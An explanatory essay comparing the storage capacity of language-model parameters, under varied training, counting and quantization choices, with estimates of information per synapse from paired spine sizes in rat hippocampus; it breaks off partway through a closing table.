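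A model can get better at predicting a passage of real text either by memorizing that passage or by learning English. Morris and colleagues call the first *unintended memorization* and the second *generalization*. They separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model, which in one version is a larger network trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 150, the smaller model has memorized 50 bits about that passage. If the smaller model needs 200 or more, it has memorized none.

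Morris and colleagues also trained models on samples of deduplicated web text. As the sample grew, total memorization rose until it neared the capacity measured on random data, then fell as the models began to predict unseen text better. One explanation they offer is that a network with no room left to store passages separately has to store what the passages share.

Models trained on the largest samples could complete some training passages correctly, but they did so about as often for passages they had not seen. Reproducing a passage is therefore weak evidence that a model memorized it. The passages that models memorized tended to contain rare words. One model with 20 million parameters, trained on text that was almost entirely English, could reproduce a whole Japanese sequence from its first token.

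This way of separating memorization from general knowledge depends on the reference model. The larger reference model was trained on the same passages, among many others, so any part of a passage that it memorized counts as general knowledge. The method may therefore undercount what the smaller model memorized.

The figure measured on random data limits how much text a large model can store verbatim. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters and about seven terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the text's size.

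### Why the figures run from 0.8 to 5

Four other studies used similar methods and found quite different values. In the oldest, *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo measured about five bits per parameter in recurrent networks, an older design that handles a sequence one step at a time and feeds its internal state back into itself. Song and Ye found the lowest value, about 0.8 bits per parameter, in very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

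*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the experiment of Morris and colleagues on adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the original model stays frozen. It found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter when training was longest. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest network that could learn a given set of random facts without error.

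| Study | What the network learned | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Random yes-or-no labels | Varied by an automatic search | 3 to 6, about 5 on average |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | Near capacity, from about 57,000 (largest network) to over four million (smallest) | 2.9 to 3.9 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random sequences | At most about 5,000 | 3.95 |
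| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random sequences | About 32,000 for the largest adapter, 150,000 or so for smaller ones | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all correct | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 in larger datasets |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 | About 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 | 0.8 |

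Training length explains part of the range. When Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of a small model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last figure roughly replicates the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same 32-bit precision.

Morris and colleagues found 3.6 bits per parameter in an experiment where a dataset just big enough to fill the largest network would have appeared about 57,000 times. Training for longer might not have brought Allen-Zhu and Li to the same figure. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched much more widely for good training settings, and with facts they still found only a little over two bits.

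Requiring every fact to be correct lowers their result somewhat. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were also nearly perfect only up to about 1.8 bits per parameter, and they stored the most information when they made some errors. The rest of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from a difference between the tasks. None of these studies trained the same network for the same time on both facts and random sequences, so the reason for the gap is still unknown.

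The choice of which parameters to count can change a result far more than training does. Every language model has an embedding table, which holds a row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave each person, place or thing its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. They report that the width a network needs, the number of parameters in each row, grows only as the logarithm of the number of facts. This seems to contradict the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter.

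Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count can give impossible estimates of bits per parameter. One study's largest dataset has 49,920 facts, each with 16,640 possible answers, so it contains about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that learned it has 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. Dividing by those alone gives 152 bits per parameter, but each parameter is a 16-bit number and can't store more than 16 bits. The table holds another 316,000 parameters, and including them lowers the result to 2.2 bits per parameter.

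In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216. When they shrank the vocabulary 48-fold, the required width rose from 6 to 45. By their formula for counting parameters, the model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter with the largest vocabulary and 1.8 with the smallest. The total number of parameters therefore predicts storage much better than the width does.

Allen-Zhu and Li left the embedding rows for unused tokens out of their parameter count. Their biographies used only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so they counted the standard small GPT-2 as having 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. Counting all of them would have lowered the result from two bits per parameter to 1.4. Leaving out the unused rows is reasonable for measuring how well working parameters store information, but anyone who applies the figure to a released model should count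 its parameters the same way.

For adapters, the parameter count includes only the parameters that training can change, and the number of bits stored per parameter depends on where the adapter is attached. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters each. Those attached to feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and those attached to attention layers stored 2.03. This doesn't conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention layers can store facts, because they trained the whole network, whereas Tan and colleagues trained only a small addition to a frozen one.

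The training procedure can also discourage a network from memorizing its data. Song and Ye used two methods that engineers use for this purpose, strong *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each step, and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Their networks were also tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Song and Ye needed the figure only to compare their own networks with one another, and they say it is not an upper limit.

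Collins and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the training settings and dataset size, with hundreds or thousands of full training runs for each type of network, and kept the best result. Their networks also reused the same parameters at each time step, and capacity rose with the number of steps, though with diminishing gains. Both the search and the reuse probably help explain why their figure is the highest.

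Collins and colleagues noted that their figure of five bits per parameter is surprisingly close to an estimate of the capacity of a synapse, the 4.7 bits reported by Bartol and colleagues. But the five bits measure stored information, calculated from labels the network had learned and could reproduce, while the 4.7 bits express how many synaptic strengths can be distinguished.

### Whether a question can retrieve the facts

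A model can store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. To test whether models could use their stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li taught trained models to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" for half of the people, then asked about the other half. A correct answer about someone in the second half shows that the model had stored the fact in a form that lets it answer a new kind of question.

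Nearly all the stored knowledge passed this test when the biographies varied in wording. Only the models filled to capacity lost some accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. In another version of the experiment, each person had a single biography, which the model saw 1,000 times unchanged. Capacity was still close to two bits per parameter, but earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had shown that models trained on such data can answer almost none of the questions. The measurement based on predictions still counts the information as stored because the models can continue the biography word for word.

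This test cannot be applied to the random sequences behind the 3.6-bit figure, because they contain nothing to ask a question about. The model instead reproduces the stored information by predicting each token from the ones before it. Allen-Zhu and Li's two-bit figure is therefore a better guide to usable knowledge, and the 3.6-bit figure is a better guide to total storage.

### Why the weights could hold more

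All these figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, partly because training may not find the best weights. When Morris and colleagues trained a network on their two largest datasets, of four and eight million sequences, it had stored less by the end of training than it did on smaller datasets. Each sequence had appeared only about 250 to 500 times, and Morris and colleagues expected the amount stored to keep rising with further training.

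Another reason is that the model's predictions may not express everything in the weights. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights and measured only 0.71 bits per trainable parameter. The frozen output layer could not make any token more than about 2% likely, so the model could save at most about half of the 11 bits per token. When they added one trainable number that multiplied all the output scores, the same adapter reached 3.23 bits per parameter. That one number could not have stored the roughly half a million additional bits.

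A related loss occurs when the frozen model has already been trained on a language. One such model needed 1,165 bits to encode a random sequence that contains only 704, because its predictions favored real text. An adapter has to remove this excess before any of the information it stores is counted, and the total omits the information used to remove it.

Theory allows much more information per parameter than any experiment has reached. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorize N facts with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the square root of N. For a million facts with yes-or-no answers, that would be on the order of a thousand parameters holding a thousand bits each. This requires parameters with far more digits than computers normally use, but it shows that the perceptron's limit does not apply to transformers. The two to four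 bits per parameter measured in transformers are what ordinary training achieves with ordinary number formats.

### Do released models follow the same rule?

The experiments used small networks and artificial data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* provides a rough check on released models, using 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. The easiest questions cover widely known facts. Some of the hardest ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work, when their papers have only a few dozen citations. The answers are hard to work out by reasoning, so a model has to have stored them.

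Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose in proportion to the logarithm of parameter count. The fit was good (R² = 0.91), and it can be used to estimate the size of models whose makers do not disclose it. These estimates are coarse, with a 90% range that extends about threefold in each direction, and a model that refuses to answer some questions will seem smaller than it is.

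This fit cannot reveal how many bits a parameter stores. Suppose every model stores c bits per parameter, and accuracy depends on the total number of bits, cN. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\log(cN) + b = a\log N + (a\log c + b)$$

The value of c only shifts the line up or down, and the line's height is unconstrained in the fit, so the same data would fit half a bit per parameter as well as four. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* takes its range of two to four bits from Allen-Zhu and Li and from Morris and colleagues.

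The test does provide evidence on whether c is similar across models. Models of the same size scored similarly, even when they came from different companies. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size had improved quickly on reasoning tests. If better training methods had steadily raised the number of facts stored per parameter, the newer models should have scored higher. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use at one time, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment would suggest.

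A similar c across models could still be much lower than two. Released models also store grammar, reasoning skills and common patterns, and most rare facts appear in their training data far fewer than 1,000 times. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space for random facts in such models is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, because training methods limit pure memorization and structured knowledge takes up much of the capacity. The probes can't settle this because 1,400 answers contain only about 13,000 bits, at about nine bits for a fact such as a founding year, while a model with a billion parameters could store two billion. Estimating a total from the score would require knowing how many facts exist at each level of obscurity, which nobody has counted.

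## What happens to stored information when parameters get fewer bits

Engineers often shrink a finished language model by quantization, which means rewriting each parameter in fewer bits, usually eight or four instead of 16. Researchers can also use quantization to find out how many bits per parameter a network needs, by counting the stored facts before and after.

A parameter cannot store more bits than its format has, and this ceiling starts to matter in very coarse formats. A *ternary* weight can be only −1, 0 or +1, so it stores at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A fully ternary network therefore cannot reach the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found at 16 bits, however well it is trained. A 4-bit network could reach two bits without breaking any rule. (In practice, a group of weights, such as 64, also shares a scale factor that multiplies all its values. A 16-bit scale factor would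 raise the ceiling by a quarter of a bit per weight.)

### Rounding a finished network

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks at 16 bits, then quantized them with GPTQ, a common method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. At eight bits, capacity stayed at two bits per parameter, even in networks that were already full. At four bits, it fell to about 0.7.

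The 8-bit result means that a trained network can lose half the bits of every parameter and keep its facts. The 4-bit result is harder to interpret, because 0.7 bits per parameter is far below the ceiling of four. The loss was much larger when the facts were long identifiers or had many possible values, although the ceiling was the same.

Rounding a trained network is a different problem from finding a good network in a coarse format. Suppose three weights must add up to 1, and training sets them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the coarse format allows only multiples of 0.25, rounding each weight to the nearest value gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25, even though 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would add up to exactly 1. GPTQ can fix a simple error like this one, but it doesn't retrain the network on its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a good 4-bit model may need quantization during training,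 but they did not test this.

### Training in the coarse format

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this in *Linger and Lose* by training GPT-2-style networks from scratch in five formats, using the same kind of invented biographies and 1,000 exposures. The networks had about 2 million to 47 million parameters, and the data contained 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than a network can store. In this kind of training, the computer updates a precise copy of each weight but uses a version rounded to the coarse format whenever the network makes a prediction, so the stored facts have to work with the coarse weights.

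The table gives their results for networks with 27 million parameters, in bits per parameter. The last two columns differ in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The usual schedule lowers it gradually throughout, and the alternative keeps it high until the last tenth of training.

| Format | Ceiling | Rounded after training | Trained in the format, gradual schedule | Trained in the format, late schedule |
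|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 1.67 to 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 1.58 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

A network trained at four bits stored about 70% as much as a 16-bit network, but rounding a finished network to four bits left a tenth or less of its stored information. The limits of 4-bit storage therefore don't explain most of the loss from rounding. After rounding to four bits, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 0.7 bits per parameter, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured 0.12 to 0.17. The results may differ because Allen-Zhu and Li reported the best result from many networks, while Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded a single network trained on more information than it could store.

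Even the results for networks trained in the coarse format aren't upper limits, because they depend on the learning rate schedule. Changing the schedule made little difference at 16 bits but more than doubled the ternary result.

Some of the ternary loss under the gradual schedule may not be a loss of facts. The measured capacity of these networks typically rose to about 0.34 bits per parameter and then collapsed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the birth month, which the networks never learned and eventually began to predict confidently but with no accuracy. In one collapsed network, the number of bits needed to record the month had risen from 3.7 per person, about the same as for a blind guess among 12 months, to 10.4. This increase of 6.7 bits was larger than the roughly 5.4 bits the network had learned about all of a person's attributes together, so the attributes added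 nothing to the measured capacity. The network still predicted cities and birth years as well as before.

A second estimate, based on the method of Morris and colleagues, showed no collapse in networks of this size. But it isn't a reliable measure of the total, because it gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for 16-bit networks when the data contained only 2.25 bits of facts per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the collapse destroys.

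Even with the better schedule, ternary networks stored only a quarter as much as 16-bit ones. Lack of room does not explain the gap, because ternary networks also fell short in another test where the data contained only about three quarters of a bit per parameter, little enough for them to hold. They learned less than half of it, while the 16-bit networks learned nearly all. Starting from a finished 16-bit network did not help, because ternary training destroyed about 90% of its stored facts within 25 exposures. The network then relearned only about as much as a ternary network trained from scratch.

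These networks were small and trained on artificial data, and most of the averages come from two to six training runs. The 3-bit and ternary networks also kept their embedding tables and output layers at four bits, which raises the ternary network's actual limit to about 1.9 bits per parameter. Still, this is the most direct evidence on how much a network can store when it learns in four bits or fewer. *Memorization Capacity of Deep Neural Networks Under Parameter Quantization* (Boo, Shin and Sung, 2019) had earlier measured capacity per parameter at different precisions in several older types of network.

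### Doubling the precision

Morris and colleagues found that increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the information stored per parameter from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, averaged over 16 network designs. Every design gained, by between 0.04 and 0.64 bits, but on average each extra bit of precision added only 0.02 bits of stored information.

More precise numbers also make training more accurate, so even this small gain may come from better parameter values in the 32-bit networks rather than from extra storage capacity.

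### Where the other bits go

A trained network's 16-bit parameters hold less than 16 bits of information each. In bfloat16, a common format, one bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent, and seven store the remaining digits. The exponent sets the number's rough size and can cover a very wide range, but trained weights are mostly of similar size. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in recent language models. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the exponent's entropy at 2.57 to 2.74 bits, so a compression program could store each parameter in about 10.6 bits on average and restore it exactly.

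Those 10.6 bits are not all stored information. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to the same format have an entropy of 10.46 bits. An untrained network with random weights would therefore have almost the same entropy as a trained one.

*Description length*, the length of the shortest message that specifies weights that work well enough, is a better guide. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1, and a 16-bit format divides this range into 65,536 equal steps. The weight's position in one of eight equal intervals records the results of three coin tosses. The first three binary digits identify the interval, and the other 13 can have any value. If training leaves the weight at a random point in the correct interval, all 16 digits look random, but a three-bit message is enough to rebuild a working network.

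Now suppose the network uses only the fractional part of the sum of two such weights. The sender and receiver can agree to set the first weight to zero and describe only the second. The message is still three bits long, or 1.5 bits per weight, although the computer stores 32 bits.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use a general version of this calculation:

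$$\text{description length} = \log_2\frac{\text{volume of all weight settings}}{\text{volume of settings with error below } \varepsilon}$$

In both examples, one eighth of the settings work, so the message length is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A stricter error limit ε leaves fewer good settings and requires a longer message. If error grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, cutting the permitted error to a quarter halves the acceptable range in each direction that affects the output. The message then needs one more bit for each of those directions.

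A message from which someone can rebuild a network also gives them all the information retrievable from it, so on average the message cannot be shorter than that information. The description length of Allen-Zhu and Li's full networks is therefore at least two bits per parameter, the amount retrievable from them, and at most about eight, because their 8-bit versions work just as well.

Urdshals and colleagues also rounded the parameters of the open Pythia language models increasingly coarsely until prediction error had risen by a fixed amount. Over much of training, later versions of a model needed finer rounding than earlier ones. This suggests that models use more of their precision as they learn, although the test measured general text prediction, not stored facts.

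#### Equivalent settings

Some different weight settings produce exactly the same output. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) gives the example of reordering the neurons in a layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, so recording one particular order takes about 8,500 bits. But if each neuron has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, this is only about 0.004 bits per weight.

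Some networks' internal values can also be rotated without changing the output, which gives more freedom in choosing the weights. He et al. used this to cut the storage of several language models by 3–5%, or about 0.5 to 0.8 bits per 16-bit weight. The saving applies to models already simplified by another compression method, because ordinary transformers lack this symmetry. Weight settings that produce exactly the same output therefore explain little of the gap, and those that produce nearly the same output probably matter much more.

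Near-equivalence is possible because a network only has to give the right answer a higher score than the wrong ones. If the right answer's score is clearly higher, small changes to the weights do not alter the result. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves this for a simple fact-storing matrix and shows that the precision each weight needs grows only with the logarithm of the matrix's width. The guarantee covers the worst possible rounding errors, so it requires far more precision than trained networks seem to need. For a width of 1,000 and 100,000 facts, the formula gives about 30 bits per weight.

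#### Digits that only training needs

Other digits are useful during training but not afterwards. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart, so if a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.05, the result rounds back to the old value. A thousand such steps should raise the weight by a fifth, but they leave it unchanged. The small changes can add up if training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight, and the finished weight can then be stored in 16 bits.

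Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured how many weight updates are lost when models that control robots are fine-tuned without a 32-bit copy of their weights. At one model's normal learning rate, 79–99% of the updates disappeared. At a tenth of that rate, keeping the copy raised the model's success on test tasks from 4% to 49%. Every version used the same number formats during the test, so the improvement came from the extra precision during training.

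Training does not always need the extra digits. *Stochastic rounding* sometimes rounds a small update up to the next available value, with a probability that makes the average correct. In the example above, each update would have about a 4% chance of moving the weight by a full step, so 1,000 updates would move it by roughly the right amount. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that 16-bit weights trained this way performed nearly as well as 32-bit weights in a pretraining experiment. Lost updates can also be harmless. *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary rounding gave better predictions than 32-bit weights in a short continuation of training.

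#### Knowledge outside the count

A network also learns things that the tests do not measure, such as grammar. In the biography experiments, this extra knowledge is too small to explain the gap. Even at 100 bits each, the 300 sentence templates would need only 30,000 bits, compared with about 55 million for the facts about a million people. Unmeasured knowledge could take up much more of a model trained on real text.

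Knowledge of the sentence templates also survives in coarse formats. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that it was worth between 9.4 and 9.9 bits per token in every format, including ternary. A low-bit model can therefore write fluent text and do well on ordinary prediction tests while storing far fewer individual facts.

### What bit-width predicts

Above eight bits, a parameter's bit-width barely helps predict how much it stores. Two networks with the same training can hold the same facts even if one uses 16 bits per parameter and the other uses eight. Below eight bits, parameters store less as bit-width falls, but the amount stored also depends on whether the network was trained in that format and on how its learning rate changed during training.

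Bit-width matters more when computer memory is fixed, because smaller parameters leave room for more of them. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's best results for each format, a 16-bit network stores about 0.1 bits of fact per bit of memory, an 8-bit network about 0.2, a 3-bit or 4-bit network about 0.3, and a ternary network a little over 0.2. By this measure, three or four bits per parameter is the most efficient so far, even though each parameter stores less than it would at 16 bits.

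## How synapse sizes yield four to five bits per synapse

Researchers have to infer how precisely learning sets a synapse's strength because, unlike a parameter in a computer, the strength can't be read out exactly. One way to do this is to find two synapses that have had the same experiences and check how closely they match.

A neuron sends spikes along a fibre called an axon and receives spikes from other neurons on branches called dendrites. In the hippocampus, most excitatory synapses sit on spines, which are tiny outgrowths of the dendrite, each with a bulb-shaped head on a thin neck. Occasionally, one axon makes synapses with two spines on the same stretch of dendrite. Both synapses then receive the same spikes from the axon and are exposed to nearly the same activity in the receiving neuron. Plasticity, the process that changes a synapse's strength, depends on activity in both neurons.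 If plasticity were perfectly precise, the two synapses should end up equally strong, so the difference in their strengths indicates how imprecise it is.

These same-axon, same-dendrite pairs are uncommon but not hard to find. *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity* examined excitatory axons that made at least two synapses in the tissue sampled. About 10% of them contacted the same dendrite more than once in the stratum radiatum, a layer of the hippocampus, and 8 to 10% did so in two layers of the cortex.

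### How alike the pairs are

Bartol and colleagues used spine head volume as a proxy for synaptic strength. Larger heads have more receptors, and the axon facing them keeps more packets of neurotransmitter ready for release. Earlier recordings had linked these features to the synapse's electrical effect.

The main sample was a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, from the stratum radiatum of region CA1. A three-dimensional reconstruction from electron microscope images of thin slices showed 449 synapses, 446 axons and 149 dendrites. Bartol and colleagues excluded synapses cut by the edge of the block and the few not on spines, which left 287. Two people each measured every spine head twice, and the typical error was about 1%.

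The block contained ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more. Bartol and colleagues left out three neighbouring spines that shared one swelling of an axon, and say that including them would not have changed the result much. The middle spine was larger than the other two, perhaps because it could draw on more of the shared neurotransmitter.

For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median CV was 0.083, at which the larger head has about 18% more volume than the smaller one. Small spines matched their partners as closely as large spines did.

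The match depended on sharing both the axon and the dendrite. Among 127 pairs of synapses from the same axon onto different dendrites, the CV was 0.39, so the larger head had more than twice the volume of the smaller. These synapses were no more alike than synapses paired at random. The chance that 17 random pairs from the block would match as closely as the pairs that shared both is about one in 5,000.

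There is good evidence that a shared history makes CA1 synapses similar in size, but the degree of similarity is less certain because the estimate comes from only 17 pairs of synapses.

### From an 18% difference to 26 strengths

The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted how many strengths fit into this range by representing each strength as a bell curve of sizes with a standard deviation of 8.3% of its mean. They placed these curves side by side until the curves covered the range.

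The count depends on how much the curves may overlap. Suppose the border between two neighbouring strengths lies halfway between their means. Bartol and colleagues spaced the means so that 69% of each bell curve falls between its own two borders, and the other 31% spills over into the neighbours. On a bell curve, the middle 69% extends 1.015 standard deviations to each side of the mean. Neighbouring means are therefore 2 × 1.015 standard deviations apart, and each strength is larger than the one below it by a factor of

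$$1 + 2 \times 0.083 \times 1.015 = 1.1685$$

The number of strengths is the number of times this factor fits into a 60-fold range:

$$N = \frac{\ln 60}{\ln 1.1685} = \frac{4.094}{0.1557} \approx 26.3, \qquad \log_2 26.3 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits}$$

The steps are equal in percentage terms, not in volume, because the differences within pairs were also about the same percentage at every size.

The 69% threshold is a convention from psychophysics, the study of how well people detect faint signals. It corresponds to a signal as strong as the noise. Bartol and colleagues also tried a threshold of 76%, which gives 23 strengths and 4.5 bits. Under a looser criterion, where an observer only has to tell two neighbouring strengths apart, a spacing of one standard deviation is enough to be right 69% of the time. The range then holds 51 strengths, or 5.7 bits.

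Errors in the other inputs have a limited effect on the number of bits, because it is the logarithm of the number of strengths. If the true CV were twice as large, the formula would give 14 strengths and 3.8 bits. If the range were 600-fold instead of 60-fold, it would give 41 strengths and 5.4 bits. A sample of 17 pairs can therefore give a reasonable idea of the number of bits, even though it can't establish that there are exactly 26 strengths.

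### Why an upper bound on variability is a lower bound on bits

The paper's title refers to an "upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity" because plasticity causes only part of the measured difference between two paired spines. Some of the difference comes from errors in tracing their outlines, and some may come from real differences in their history, such as one spine being older. Plasticity is therefore at least as precise as the pairs suggest. Greater precision would allow more strengths in the same range, so Bartol and colleagues call 26 a minimum. That minimum applies to the number of strengths a synapse could take, not to the amount of information that learning has stored there.

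Plasticity may control more than head volume. Spine neck diameter was also similar within pairs (r² = 0.70), although it is only weakly related to head volume across all spines. Neck length was not well matched within pairs. If neck diameter affects how a synapse works, a count based on head volume misses part of the synapse's state.

### How a noisy synapse can be so precise

Synapses in the hippocampus are unreliable, and many spikes trigger no neurotransmitter release. It is surprising that two such synapses match in size to within 8%, because each has its own random series of successes and failures.

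Averaging over many spikes could explain it. Suppose that n spikes arrive and each has a probability p of causing a release. The average number of releases is np, and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), so the CV is √((1 − p)/(np)). Setting this equal to the measured CV and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p \times 0.083^2}$$

A synapse that responds to one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes. This takes 22 minutes if the axon fires once a second, and 52 seconds if it fires 25 times a second. A synapse that responds to one spike in two needs only about 145 spikes. These are minimums because they include only one source of noise. Bartol and colleagues list nine others, including random opening of receptors and differences in the local supply of proteins.

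The enzyme CaMKII, which helps strengthen synapses, provides a known mechanism for such slow averaging by adding up calcium signals over minutes to hours. The calculation therefore shows that the observed precision is possible, but not that synapses achieve it this way.

The same noise limits how quickly the rest of the brain can use a synapse's strength, because a single incoming spike is not enough to determine which of 26 strengths the synapse has.

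### Counting only the sizes that occur

The formula fills the whole range with evenly spaced strengths, whether or not any spine has the corresponding size. Samavat and colleagues instead sorted the actual spines into bins. They used the ten pairs and 288 spines from the CA1 block and left out the pairs from the other two rats.

They report a median CV of 0.12 for the pairs, which looks much less precise than 0.083. Most of the difference seems to come from the definition of standard deviation. Their formula divides by one less than the number of measurements, a standard correction for small samples. With two measurements, this makes the result √2 times larger, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117. The same factor accounts for differences between the two groups of papers' results for another part of the hippocampus, described below.

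Binning starts with the smallest spine, which forms the first bin together with every spine whose CV with it is below 0.12. The smallest spine left over starts the second bin, and so on until none remain. With this definition, a CV of 0.12 means that one volume is about 1.19 times the other, so a bin that starts at 0.0100 cubic micrometres ends at about 0.0119. If the next spine measures 0.0130, it starts a new bin, and the gap between 0.0119 and 0.0130 adds no bins.

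This procedure gave 24 bins. The full set of spines covers a 163-fold range, which would fit about 30 bins of this width without gaps. A larger sample would probably fill some gaps, so the count could rise.

The share of spines in each bin also gives an entropy, which the older method could not provide. The entropy was 4.1 bits, compared with a maximum of 4.59 bits if the spines were spread evenly over the 24 sizes. Samavat and colleagues note that an even spread over 17 sizes would hold as much information as the uneven spread they measured.

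Resampling the data gave a standard error of 5.4 for the number of sizes and 0.39 bits for the entropy. The two methods' results for CA1 therefore agree as well as can be expected from so few pairs.

Samavat and colleagues had to choose a bin width, although they describe their method as having no free parameters because it does not require choosing an overlap between bell curves. They used the median difference within pairs. Half the pairs differ by at least that much, so two synapses with the same history will often fall into different bins. Wider bins would have kept more of these pairs together and resulted in fewer bins.

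#### One very large spine

The binning method is much less sensitive to unusual spines. An earlier study of CA1 found a spine head of 0.55 cubic micrometres, larger than any in the block. Adding it to the data raises the number of bins only from 24 to 25, because the new spine gets its own bin and the empty range between it and the next largest spine adds none.

The older method fills that empty stretch with bell curves. Samavat and colleagues report that it would give 39 strengths instead of 26, and they attribute the increase to the one added spine. But part of the increase arises because the 26 strengths cover only the 60-fold range of the paired spines, whereas the 39 cover the range of all the spines in the block plus the large one. By the 2015 formula, the 163-fold range of all the spines already gives about 33 strengths, so the large spine adds only about six. Gaining six strengths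 from one spine is still a weakness of the method, and it would get worse with larger samples, which are more likely to include extreme sizes.

#### What the press made of the numbers

The 4.1 bits measure the uncertainty about a synapse's size before it is observed, given how common each of the 24 sizes is. A press release from the Salk Institute (2024), where part of the team works, mistakenly stated that each of the 24 strength categories held between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The figure applies to all the categories together, in the same way that a die roll has 2.6 bits of entropy across its six faces.

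Learning that a synapse belongs to a particular category provides more information when the category is rarer. The most common category contains 36 of the 288 spines, or one in eight, so finding a synapse there provides three bits. Finding one in a category with only one spine would provide more than eight bits.

The 2015 result, which came from rat synapses, also led to a confusing headline in Scientific American, *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. The comparison was between 26 synapse sizes and an older division into small, medium and large. The number of sizes increases almost tenfold, but the number of bits only triples, from 1.6 to 4.7.

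### A different figure next door

The dentate gyrus is a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, where much of the input from the cortex arrives. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2015 formula to synapses there and found far fewer distinguishable strengths.

Bromer and colleagues also tested whether the number changes after long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength caused by intense stimulation. Neuroscientists often use it as a laboratory model of learning. The researchers implanted electrodes in two rats and delivered 50 short bursts of high-frequency pulses to one side of the brain, leaving the other as a control. The response to a test pulse rose by an average of 41% on the stimulated side. Half an hour after the stimulation began, they preserved the brains for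 electron microscopy.

On the control side, the pairs had a median CV of 0.46 and spine heads covered a 73-fold range, so the formula gives 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits. On the stimulated side, the CV was 0.26 and the range was 236-fold, which gives 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. Stimulation produced more small spines and more large ones, while the total area of synapses per micrometre of dendrite stayed the same.

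Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, reanalysed these spines with the binning method and added two rats whose brains they preserved two hours after stimulation. Their CVs for the original rats, 0.65 and 0.37, are √2 times the 0.46 and 0.26 reported by Bromer and colleagues because the two papers define the CV differently. The table therefore shows how much larger one spine head was than the other in a pair with the median CV, and includes the CA1 results for comparison.

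| Synapses | Larger head ÷ smaller head | By the 2015 formula | By binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA1 | 1.2 | 26 sizes, 4.7 bits | 24 sizes, 4.1 bits |
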